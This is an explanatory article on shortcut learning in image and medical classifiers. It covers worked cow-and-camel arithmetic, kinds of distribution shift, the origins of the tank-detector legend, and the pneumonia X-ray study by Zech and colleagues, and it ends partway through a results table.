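# Shortcut learning: models that fail on rare combinations of familiar features

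## What a shortcut is and why a rare combination exposes it

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model learns to rely on something that usually accompanies the right answer, such as the grass in photographs of cows, and then gives wrong answers when the two don't appear together. The model can still score very well on the usual tests. Researchers have found the problem in image recognition, medicine and language processing, and have called it dataset bias, spurious correlation or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that the failures described by these names are largely symptoms of one problem, and much of the vocabulary below follows theirs.

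### Training, testing and what the ordinary test misses

Most of the models discussed here come from supervised training. People collect examples, such as photographs, and label each one with the answer the model should give ("cow" or "camel"). The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns a photograph into a guess. A training program runs the photographs through the formula, measures how far the guesses are from the labels (the loss), and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the average loss over the training set. It repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or standard training. It does not specify which properties of a photograph the formula should use, so the formula can use any property that reduces the average loss.

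Memorising the photographs would also bring the loss down. To detect this, developers set aside a random part of the collection before training and measure the share of these held-out photographs that the model gets right, called its average accuracy. Because the split is random, the test photographs follow the same distribution as the training photographs (the two sets are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). The test is therefore good at detecting memorisation but bad at detecting anything the whole collection has in common. If 95% of the cows in the collection stand on grass, about 95% of the cows in the test set do too.

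Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a model might learn by which tests they pass. Their toy task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The rule "star if there is a white pixel" fails on the training set because both shapes contain white pixels. A rule that fits the training pictures but fails on held-out ones has overfitted. At least three rules pass both tests: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by location. No i.i.d. test can separate these three, but an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test can. The location rule fails when stars appear where the moons used to be, and the pixel-count rule fails when the sizes vary, while the shape rule still works in both cases. The simple three-layer network they trained had learned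 the location rule, and it did no better than guessing once they controlled for location.

A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but is not based on what the task is about. People decide what that is. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network could not infer it from the star-and-moon training set.

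The core feature is the part of the input that defines the right answer, such as the animal in an animal photograph. A spurious attribute is a property that accompanies the label in most of the training data but does not define it, such as the background. A group is all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, which *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) writes as g = (y, a), with y for the label and a for the attribute. Two animals and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any of them.

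Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) surveyed publications and found four ideas of what makes a correlation spurious, often several in one paper: it does not generalise to new data (44% of papers), it is irrelevant to the task (36%), it does harm (28%), or a person would not use it (18%). A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not another, as the cow example will show.

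### Ten thousand cows and camels

The cows come from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network learns to call green landscapes cows and beige ones camels, and then fails on perfectly easy pictures of cows on a beach. With made-up numbers, a collection of 10,000 photographs might look like this:

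| | Pasture | Sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Camels | 250 | 4,750 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A classifier that uses only the background gets 9,500 photographs right, so its average accuracy is 95%. But it calls every cow on sand a camel and every camel on pasture a cow, so its accuracy on those two groups is 0%. A classifier that uses only the animal and is right 94% of the time in every group has an average accuracy of 94%. A developer who chooses between them by average accuracy on the ordinary test will ship the one that uses the background.

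The collection has 5,000 photographs of each animal and 5,000 of each background, so a gap is hard to spot. It appears only when animal and background are counted together, because two of the four combinations each make up just 2.5% of the photographs. A cow on sand is a rare combination, meaning a legitimate group with few training examples, even though cows and sand are each common.

Those 500 exceptions in the training data contradict the background rule. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) makes this point about a version of the example in which 80% of the cow photographs contain grass. Since the other 20% do not, grass cannot be what makes an animal a cow. Standard training makes poor use of this information, partly because it tends to pick up the simpler cue first, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows for a small network,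 and partly because a large network can memorise the exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes this as a particular weakness of overparameterised models, which have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit the data. Such a model can classify all 10,000 training photographs correctly and still misclassify a new photograph of a cow on sand.

### How much use of the background is justified

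One might conclude that a good classifier ignores the background. If the aim is average accuracy, that is false.

Of the 5,000 photographs on pasture, 4,750 show cows and 250 show camels, so pasture alone gives odds of 19 to 1 for a cow. Sand gives 19 to 1 for a camel. By Bayes' rule, these odds multiply with the evidence from the animal itself, provided that how clearly each kind of animal shows does not depend on the background. In a blurred photograph on sand, the visible shape might be ten times as likely to come from a cow as from a camel. The combined odds of a cow are then 10 to 19, so "camel" is the better answer, with a probability of 19/29, or about 66%, although it is wrong for every cow in such photographs.

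The same arithmetic applies to the classifier that reads the animal with 94% accuracy. If it outputs only a verdict, "cow" or "camel", that verdict carries odds of 94 to 6, or 15.7 to 1, which is less than the background's 19 to 1. The best way to combine the two is therefore to ignore the verdict and go by the background alone. If the verdict is right 96% of the time, its odds are 24 to 1, and the best rule ignores the background instead. The best rule changes at 95% accuracy.

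Real classifiers have graded evidence, so the best rule uses both the animal and the background. Suppose the animal yields a score that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at +1.55 for cows and −1.55 for camels. Cutting at zero gives the 94% classifier again. The highest average accuracy comes from moving the cut by ln 19 / (2 × 1.55), or about 0.95, in a direction that depends on the background. On pasture the classifier should answer "cow" unless the score falls below −0.95, and on sand only if the score exceeds +0.95.

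| Rule | Common groups | Rare groups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Animal only | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Best combination for the average | 99.4% | 73% | 98.1% |

The rule in the last line is the Bayes-optimal classifier, meaning that no other rule has a higher average accuracy on the same evidence (*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, 2023). It is four points more accurate than the animal-only rule on average, but 21 points less accurate on cows on sand. When the evidence from the animal is unclear, the rule follows the background, which is misleading in the rare groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a similar model of two features with bell-shaped distributions. No single weighting is best for both groups in that model, because the best linear rule for the majority gives positive weight to both features, while the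 best one for the minority gives negative weight to the spurious feature.

Trained models often go further than this. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, proposed to measure the excess. They generate data with two features of known reliability, train a model, and then probe it on a grid of feature values to see whether its decisions line up more with the shortcut or with the core feature. They do the same for the optimal classifier and subtract:

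shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

In one series of experiments, the core feature indicated the label 90% of the time and the shortcut only 85%, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Hermann and colleagues found the same kind of over-reliance when they trained a standard image classifier on birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. People also use context. According to Geirhos and colleagues, they recognise an object faster where they expect it, but their recognition suffers much less than a network's when the context is missing.

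In a purer case, the model has no good reason to rely on the shortcut at all. A cow in a sharp photograph, for example, can be identified without the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a simple version of this case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each input is a list of 300 numbers. One is the label itself, one is a shortcut that is ten times as large and agrees with the label 90% of the time in training, and the other 298 are noise. A linear model could get everything right by using the first number alone. After standard training on 1,000 examples, it got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Its test accuracy was about 90% when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% when it did not. The model had used the shortcut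 for most of the training data and memorised the exceptions by fitting the noise.

The distinction matters because, when the reliance is optimal, improving performance on the rare groups lowers average accuracy, and someone has to decide that the trade-off is worthwhile. When the reliance is excessive, a better training method could improve both the rare groups and the average. Formal definitions do not all cover both cases. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none in use. By that definition, the example of Puli and colleagues contains no spurious feature, because the core feature already determines the label. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) requires only that the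 feature's relationship to the label change between training and test, while the core feature's relationship stays the same. This definition seems more useful because it covers both the sharp and the blurred photographs.

### Rare combinations, new sources and new kinds of input

These failures happen in three situations, which differ in what has changed and in who could notice. People often describe them all by saying that the input was unlike the model's training data, which obscures the differences.

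A shortcut can fail on a rare combination inside the intended domain even when the data hasn't changed. The classifier receives the same mixture of photographs as before, one in forty of them a cow on sand, and the background rule still scores 95%. Anyone who monitors overall accuracy sees no problem, even though a farmer whose cows graze by the sea gets a wrong answer every time.

A new source of data changes the mixture itself. Suppose the classifier is used in a coastal region where only half the photographs show the usual pairing. The background rule's accuracy always equals the share of usual pairings, so it drops to 50%. It drops to 10% where the pairing reverses and only one photograph in ten is of the usual kind. The combination in the table above that was best for the old mixture falls to 86% in the half-and-half region and 75% under the reversal, while the animal-only rule stays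 at 94% throughout. The combination and the animal-only rule are equally accurate when about 80% of the photographs show the usual pairing. A change of that size is plausible. *Invariant Risk Minimization* uses a hypothetical example of two countries in which 80% and 90% of the cows stand on pasture. The drop is also hard to predict without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data and found that they fail where the groups involve a strong spurious correlation.

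Some inputs are of a wholly new kind, such as a camel in snow, a llama, or a picture from a thermal camera, and don't fit in any cell of the table. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) calls this a diversity shift, where test examples contain patterns absent from training. It distinguishes this from a correlation shift, where the features are familiar and only their pairing has changed.

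In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) made related distinctions within the joint table of attributes. Under "spurious correlation", two attributes go together in training but are independent in the test. Under "low-data drift", one value of an attribute is rare in training, as if the collection held only a handful of photographs taken on sand, whatever the animal. Under "unseen data shift", a value is missing from training altogether. The researchers trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, and no method was best across all datasets and shifts, so a method that helps with one shift may do little for another.

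Real cases can fit more than one category. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes subpopulation shift, as in a collection of celebrity portraits with very few blond men, from domain shift, as in tissue slides that come from three hospitals in training and a fourth in the test. The fourth hospital may well bring both a new pairing of stain and diagnosis and a stain that was absent from the training data. A combination can also be missing from training entirely. If the training photographs included no cows on sand, cows and sand would each still be familiar. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls the ability to handle such unknown combinations of known concepts compositional generalisation. A missing combination is harder than a rare one because no training photograph of a cow then contradicts the background rule.

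### Why limits on single properties do not exclude a rare combination

Engineers who build safety-critical systems write down the conditions under which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. This usually starts as a list of parameters with a permitted range for each. For the animal classifier, the list might require that the animal is a cow or a camel, the background is pasture or sand, the photograph was taken in daytime, and the image has at least a certain number of pixels. A sufficiently detailed daytime photograph of a cow on sand meets every condition, because separate limits on separate properties allow every combination of the permitted values. No choice of such limits can exclude cows on sand while still permitting both animals and both backgrounds.

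Excluding a rare combination of two features requires a condition on the pair, because separate ranges for each feature still allow it. Aviation has long used such conditions. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) give the example of the flight envelope, which specifies the permitted combinations of altitude and airspeed. They note that a design domain is in practice often only part of the region that the ranges span. For learned systems, the relations are harder to write down. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) observe that ranges can be quite evident, while the connections between parameters are sometimes "almost impossible to define beforehand", for instance where they depend on the weather.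 Excluding the rare combination would also be wrong for a cow classifier. An aircraft outside its envelope is usually in danger and should not be there, but a cow on a beach is still a cow, and the classifier should recognize it.

The alternative is to keep the combinations in and check that the data cover them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for test data that cover the whole design domain. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They divide each parameter into bins, list all combinations of bins, strike out those that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, and look for any remaining combination that no test scenario has reached. For a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions, they struck out roughly 60% of the combinations. But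 the list grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The celebrity portraits have 40 yes-or-no attributes, so covering every combination would take over a trillion pictures (*Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data*, 2025).

Checking only pairs of attributes is manageable, since forty yes-or-no attributes have 780 pairs and 3,120 combinations of paired values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the number of combinations of t values that occur in the data, divided by the number that are possible. For the cows and camels, one-way coverage is 4 out of 4, and two-way coverage is also 4 out of 4 because every cell contains at least one example. The background rule still fails despite this full coverage.

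Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once it contains a single data point, and they warn that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. The table has 250 cows on sand, so that combination is covered, but the background rule gets all 250 wrong. A developer has to compute the accuracy for each cell to discover this. With a fifth of the collection held out, each rare cell would contain about 50 test photographs, enough to distinguish 0% accuracy from 94%, but too few to distinguish 94% from 90%. The developer also needs to have recorded the background of each photograph, and so to have already suspected that it mattered.

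## The tank-detector story: what is documented and how it was retold

The best-known example of developers who did not suspect that their model relied on the background is a story about the US Army. In the 2008 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, the Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged enemy tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each kind, and it classifies all the others correctly. The Pentagon soon returns it because it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

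Lecturers, textbook writers and journalists have repeated the tank-detector story for more than thirty years, but the failure it describes probably never happened. The essayist Gwern Branwen collected more than twenty versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and could not find a first-hand report of the failure.

### Tellings from 1991 to 2017

The oldest dated telling in Branwen's collection is a similar story in the fourth episode of the BBC series *The Machine That Changed the World*, broadcast on 8 November 1991. The teller was apparently the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, sets the story in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s and 1960s. In this version the weather is reversed, and the army photographs the woods without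 tanks on a cloudy day and the same woods with tanks on a sunny day. The network does well on pictures held back from training, but when the researchers take more pictures in the same woods to make sure, it fails on them.

The brothers used the story to argue about generalisation. They thought the network had generalised perfectly well, but from the difference between woods with and without shadows, which meant nothing to the researchers. They concluded that a network would have to share much with the human brain, including its size, architecture and socialisation, before it generalised as people do.

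They introduced the story as a "legend". One of them, Hubert Dreyfus, repeated it almost word for word in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, also from 1992, but left out the word "legend" and so presented the story as fact. The blogger Jeff Kaufman noticed the omission in *Detecting Tanks* (2015).

Fernando Pereira, a computer scientist, passed on another version in September 1994 in RISKS, an online digest about computer failures. This version involves a US defence contractor and doesn't mention weather; the tank images differ from the others in average intensity. Pereira called the story possibly apocryphal and asked whether it had happened or was just "urban folklore". Goodacre, Neal and Kell were less careful in a 1994 tutorial on mass spectrometry, which presents the story as an excellent example of an unrepresentative training set. Their source was another BBC programme, *Horizon*.

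Fraser (1998) moved the story to the 1980s. In this version, the Pentagon wants to protect its tanks by fitting each one with a camera to detect threats. The team takes 200 photographs and locks half of them in a vault. The network passes the test on the vault photographs, but the Pentagon is slightly suspicious and commissions a new set, on which the network's answers are completely random. Fraser added that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates how hard it is to find out what a network has learned. A 2003 computing textbook by Null and Lobur also has 200 photographs with half of them hidden, but presents the story as a real US military project. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the parable might or might not be fact.

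Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told two stories on video in 2011. In the first, a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores himself and saw that the two sets had different notes in one bottom corner of the page. His friend checked and agreed that the perceptron had used them. In the second story, a perceptron separates forest scenes with and without camouflaged tanks, and the researchers discover a few hours later that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, so that one set was slightly darker. Minsky gave no names or date for the second story and placed it only at "one of our research institutions".

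Tomaso Poggio of MIT told the story as a "classic parable" in The New York Times' *Why Stanford Researchers Tried to Create a 'Gaydar' Machine* (2017), an article about a program that guessed people's sexual orientation from dating photographs. In his version, the program distinguishes American tanks from Russian ones.

Some less famous versions differ even more. Lecture notes from Rice University (2002) set the story in the Gulf War. Gordon Rugg's statistics textbook (2007) describes NATO researchers and a failed demonstration to the military. In Blay Whitby's introduction to AI (2012), the network responds to the angle of the shadows.

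| Telling | Set in | Who | Photographs | Giveaway cue | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus brothers, 1992 | Early days of the perceptron | "The army" | No number | Tanks in sun, empty woods under cloud | Researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Pereira, 1994 | No date | US defence contractor | No number | Average intensity | Client supplied new images |
| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s | Pentagon | 200 | Tanks under cloud, empty woods in sun | Pentagon commissioned a new set |
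| Rice lecture, 2002 | Gulf War | US military | No number | Sharp photographs of friendly tanks, fuzzy ones of enemy tanks | Real tanks fired at nothing or at everything |
| Rugg, 2007 | No date | NATO researchers | No number | NATO tanks in Arizona sun, Warsaw Pact tanks in grey winter | Live demonstration |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | No date | US Army | 200 | Tanks under cloud, empty forest in sun | Pentagon ran its own tests |
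| Minsky, 2011 | No date | US research institution | Two rolls of film | Development of the film | Researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | No date | Research team | No number | Morning or afternoon shadows | Network answered "tank" when a dune hid the whole tank |
| The New York Times, 2017 | No date | US Army | No number | American tanks in sun, Russian tanks under cloud | Analysts realised later |

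Branwen reads this variety as a sign of an urban legend, along with the neat moral, the prestigious institution and the tellers who always credit somebody else. The variety alone is weak evidence, since people also garble true stories. It matters more that references for the tank story usually end with Dreyfus, who gave no source. In Branwen's experience, a few of the references for a garbled true story lead back to an obscure original that is different but recognisable. For example, people often repeat that the founders of AI expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. The original is a 1955 proposal for ten people to spend two months on AI and make a significant advance.

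### The search for an origin

Kaufman looked for the story's source in a 2015 post. One candidate was a collection of military images recorded at Fort Carson in November 1993, but that was too late, since the story had been in print since 1992. Kaufman thought someone had probably made the story up, because even the early tellers called it a legend, it lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts, and nobody had come forward to correct it. In 2017 a reader pointed Kaufman to a much older candidate, a 1964 paper by Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, and Kaufman conceded that people had worked on tank detection far earlier than he had assumed.

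Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who founded an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, had come forward, but only in private. He wrote to Yudkowsky on 26 February 2013 that the story "comes from me". About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how "a random net could be trained to detect the tanks" in a picture. Fredkin then stood up and said it was obvious that the picture with the tanks was taken on a sunny day and the picture of the empty field on a cloudy one. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

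This was a comment from the audience, and Fredkin did not claim that anyone ever checked it. Branwen infers that nobody confirmed it, because Fredkin knew everyone in a small field and would surely have heard of a confirmation and mentioned it. That seems likely, but it relies on an omission from an email Fredkin wrote fifty years after the event.

Kanal and Randall's work is better documented. In 1962 and 1963 they worked at Philco-Ford on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for an Army agency. Their system had a first layer of simple units, each covering a small patch of the image, and two further layers of weighted decisions fed by the first. They set the weights by statistical estimation instead of the step-by-step training described earlier. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked so well that the Army agency classified the final reports of the previously unclassified project.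 The promised money went to a group working on optical filters. Neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure or a field test.

The group had also thought about brightness. A project report of 1962 describes preparing the images with a Laplacian, a filter that responds to edges. In its common digital form, the filter replaces the brightness I of each pixel with

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4 I(x, y)

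Take a pixel of brightness 100 whose neighbours have 90, 110, 100 and 140. The neighbours add up to 440 and four times the pixel is 400, so L is 40. If the whole picture is brighter by 50, the neighbours add up to 640 and four times the pixel is 600, so L is still 40. A constant added to every pixel cancels, and according to the report, the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale". The system then worked on images reduced to black and white. A network that receives such images can't do what Fredkin and Minsky described, which was simply to add up the light in the scene.

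Branwen concludes from this that the research behind the legend could not have had the legend's flaw. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the filter removes even changes in brightness but keeps edges, including the edges of shadows. In the Dreyfus version, the network tells the photographs apart by their shadows. The only evidence against the same flaw in the actual research is Branwen's impression that the photographs were taken in similar, perhaps controlled, light.

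The conclusion also assumes that Fredkin had heard about Kanal and Randall's system. Branwen suggests a chain of events that leads from their work to the legend, and its links differ a lot in how well anyone can support them:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Kanal and Randall built a system to recognise tanks | Documented in their 1964 paper |
| The Army classified the final reports | Kanal's recollection, 1991 |
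| Fredkin suggested at a talk that a network had learned brightness | Fredkin's recollection, 2013 |
| The talk was about Kanal and Randall's system | Branwen's conjecture |
| Listeners retold the suggestion as a finding | Branwen's conjecture |
| Secrecy kept Kanal and Randall from correcting it | Branwen's conjecture |
| Later tellers invented the discovery of the error | Branwen's conjecture |
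| A version reached Dreyfus, whose writings spread it | The writings exist; how the story reached Dreyfus is conjecture |

A little evidence supports the conjectures. In 2017, the linguist Chris Brew recalled hearing the story in 1984, with pigeons instead of the network, so it may have circulated for years before the Dreyfus brothers wrote it down. A former student recalled that in classes at MIT around 1997, Minsky told a version in which the results were classified, as Kanal's were.

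But Fredkin's "random net" is an odd description of a system with carefully estimated weights, and other groups were showing trainable image recognisers at the time. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition*, for example, covers a 22 March 1963 briefing on two such machines. Fredkin may have heard a different speaker, who used unfiltered images. Branwen replies to such suggestions that another Army programme would have left spin-offs or declassified reports by now. On this evidence, the usual version of the story has no known basis, and its descent from Kanal and Randall is a plausible guess.

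### Memorised photographs, a biased collection and a changed setting

People who retell the story mostly agree on the moral, but they describe different faults. In Andrew Ilachinski's 2001 book on cellular automata, the network learns every image in the Army's database and then does no better than chance on images from outside the training set. Those are symptoms of memorisation, or overfitting, but Ilachinski blames the time of day. His explanation works only if the new images came from a different source, because a network that had learned the lighting would have done well on more images from the same biased database.

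The versions of the Dreyfus brothers, Fraser and Yudkowsky are about a biased collection, and they are careful to exclude memorisation first. With Yudkowsky's numbers, the collection looks like this:

| | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 100 | 0 |
| No tank | 0 | 100 |

The cow and camel data included 500 exceptions that contradicted the background rule, but the data in the tank story has none, because two of the four combinations are missing. The labels therefore fit "cloudy or sunny" exactly as well as the intended rule, "tank or no tank".

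Holding back half of the photographs doesn't change this. The held-out half has 50 cloudy pictures with tanks and 50 sunny pictures without. Random guessing would get all 100 right about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so a perfect score almost certainly wasn't luck. It also rules out a network that has only memorised the other half. But a network that detects only whether the sky is cloudy would get 100 out of 100, and so would one that recognises tanks perfectly, so the score can't distinguish between them. Taking 10,000 photographs on the same days would not help.

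New photographs help if tanks and weather vary independently in them. Suppose half of the new pictures contain a tank, and a share c of each half is cloudy. The weather rule is right about the cloudy tanks and the sunny empty scenes, so its accuracy is

½ × c + ½ × (1 − c) = ½

whatever the weather was. This is the chance result that the Pentagon gets in the story. If every new picture came from a single sunny day, the accuracy would also be 50%, but the network would answer "no tank" every time, which someone would probably notice. Whitby's version needs only one picture. A morning scene in which a dune hides the whole tank belongs, as far as the camera can tell, to a combination that the training set lacked.

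The third fault is a change of setting. In another unsourced anecdote, a Reddit user recalled in 2015 that the US Army had tested image-recognising missile seekers in the 1980s, with excellent results on NATO tanks in northern Germany and shockingly bad ones elsewhere. The seekers had picked up on the trees, so they responded to other vehicles in the same forests and missed tanks on desert ranges. They might have done well even on new photographs from those forests if most vehicles there were tanks, so the developers would have needed pictures from the desert to find the fault.

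These faults also need different fixes. More photographs of the same kind can reduce memorisation, but fixing the weather problem requires photographs of tanks in the sun and empty woods under cloud. Even then, the detector may fail in deserts if the collection contains none.

### Whether to keep telling it

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story, even as a parable, because discussions of AI risk already rely too much on fiction and a myth can't show how common or serious biased data is. People who build diagnostic tools need real failures to test them on. The story may also make listeners complacent by making neural networks seem like toys whose mistakes are funny and easy to spot. Branwen worries more about systems that pursue a badly chosen objective, which better data can't fix.

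The tank story is Incident 29 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems, under the title *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. The entry describes the story as "potentially apocryphal" but lists the US government as both the alleged developer and the injured party. It dates the incident to 20 September 2011, the day an internet commenter called the story "probably apocryphal". The AI Incident Database (2022) listed Incident 29 as a candidate for removal because it no longer fit the database's criteria, but the entry was still there in 2026.

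Many real examples could replace the tank-detector story. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to attack tanks, but the dogs ran to Soviet tanks instead of German ones. They had trained on Soviet tanks and apparently recognised the fuel. In a machine-learning competition on photographs of fish, a network seemed to solve the task almost at once but then failed on the organisers' validation images, because it could predict the kind of fish from the boat. Later sections cover cases from medicine and a wolf classifier that its developers deliberately trained badly and that relied on snow.

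Branwen also argues that a modern image classifier would be unlikely to fail in exactly this way. Developers usually standardise the pixel values, which removes much of the difference between bright and dim pictures. They also train on altered copies of each photograph, some of them lighter or darker, which makes overall brightness a poor guide to the label. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images when Branwen wrote, apply small filters across the picture and tend to pick up edges and shapes. Most developers of a tank detector would start from a network already trained on a million or more varied photographs. If the network still learned only brightness, a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influence its answer would not highlight the tank.

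Two engineers, Henderson and Rothe, tried something close to this in 2017. They quoted Yudkowsky's version as a reason for building a heatmap tool and used the tool on a picture of a tank. Covering the treads changed the network's answer, while covering the sky made little difference. The result is reassuring about that network, which had been trained on a large general collection of images. It does not show what the network would do after further training on 200 photographs in which every tank stands under a cloudy sky.

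Brightness is also an unusually easy cue to remove. Standardising the pixels removes differences in brightness but leaves grass, snow and shadows, which a network that is good at edges and textures can readily use. The bird classifier of Hermann and colleagues, a standard modern network, relied too much on the background. The section on vision-language models covers how far larger and more varied training data helps. Branwen accepts that biased data is a real problem but thinks the damage is usually partial, and cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros. When they moved a car classifier from one photograph collection to another, its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, and none of their classifiers fell to near zero. However, an average like this can hide a group of images on which the classifier always fails.

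Finally, Branwen argues that such errors tend to correct themselves, because each mistake a system makes in use gives its developers a new counterexample to train on. This requires someone to discover the right answer and send it to the developers, as the Pentagon does in the story. A farmer with cows on a beach may not do this, and complaints about a rare combination may be too few for anyone to see a pattern.

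The best reason to take the story seriously comes from Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose account Branwen includes. Dietterich's team wanted to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were kept in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, a kind of heatmap, showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

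Dietterich is a named witness to the team's own mistake, and no one has found such a witness for the tank story. Modern safeguards such as standardising the pixels and lightening or flipping the pictures would not have removed the bubbles, and a preference for edges and small shapes might even have made them easier to learn. The heatmap exposed the problem, as Branwen would expect, but only because someone looked at it despite the good results.

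Dietterich's advice is to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had drawn vials from all 54 boxes in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many kinds of insect and been almost useless for telling them apart, even if nobody had thought of bubbles beforehand. But this only works for people who control how their pictures are taken. A hospital can't randomize this way because it X-rays patients as they fall ill, on whichever machine is nearest.

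## Hospital markers, chest drains and rulers in medical images

Hospital staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, the emergency department has its own scanner, and a dermatologist worried about a mole may lay a ruler beside it. These practices leave traces in the images, and a network trained to detect disease can rely on those traces instead of signs of the disease. The evidence for this is far better than for the tank story, because named researchers have measured it on real hospital images.

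### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American hospital systems:

| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
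| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Pneumonia was roughly thirty times as common at Mount Sinai as elsewhere. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

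A network can exploit such a difference only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and on new images it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai X-rays (99.98%). One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which varies between hospitals. But the network did not need the token, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 patches, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspect that the network also picked up subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

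Medical studies usually report a model's AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Now take a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Of the pneumonia images from these two systems, 91.5% are from Mount Sinai, and of the images without pneumonia, 79.9% are from NIH. For a rule with only two scores, the AUC is the average of these shares:

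(0.915 + 0.799) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on held-out images. Their actual networks had the following AUCs:

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

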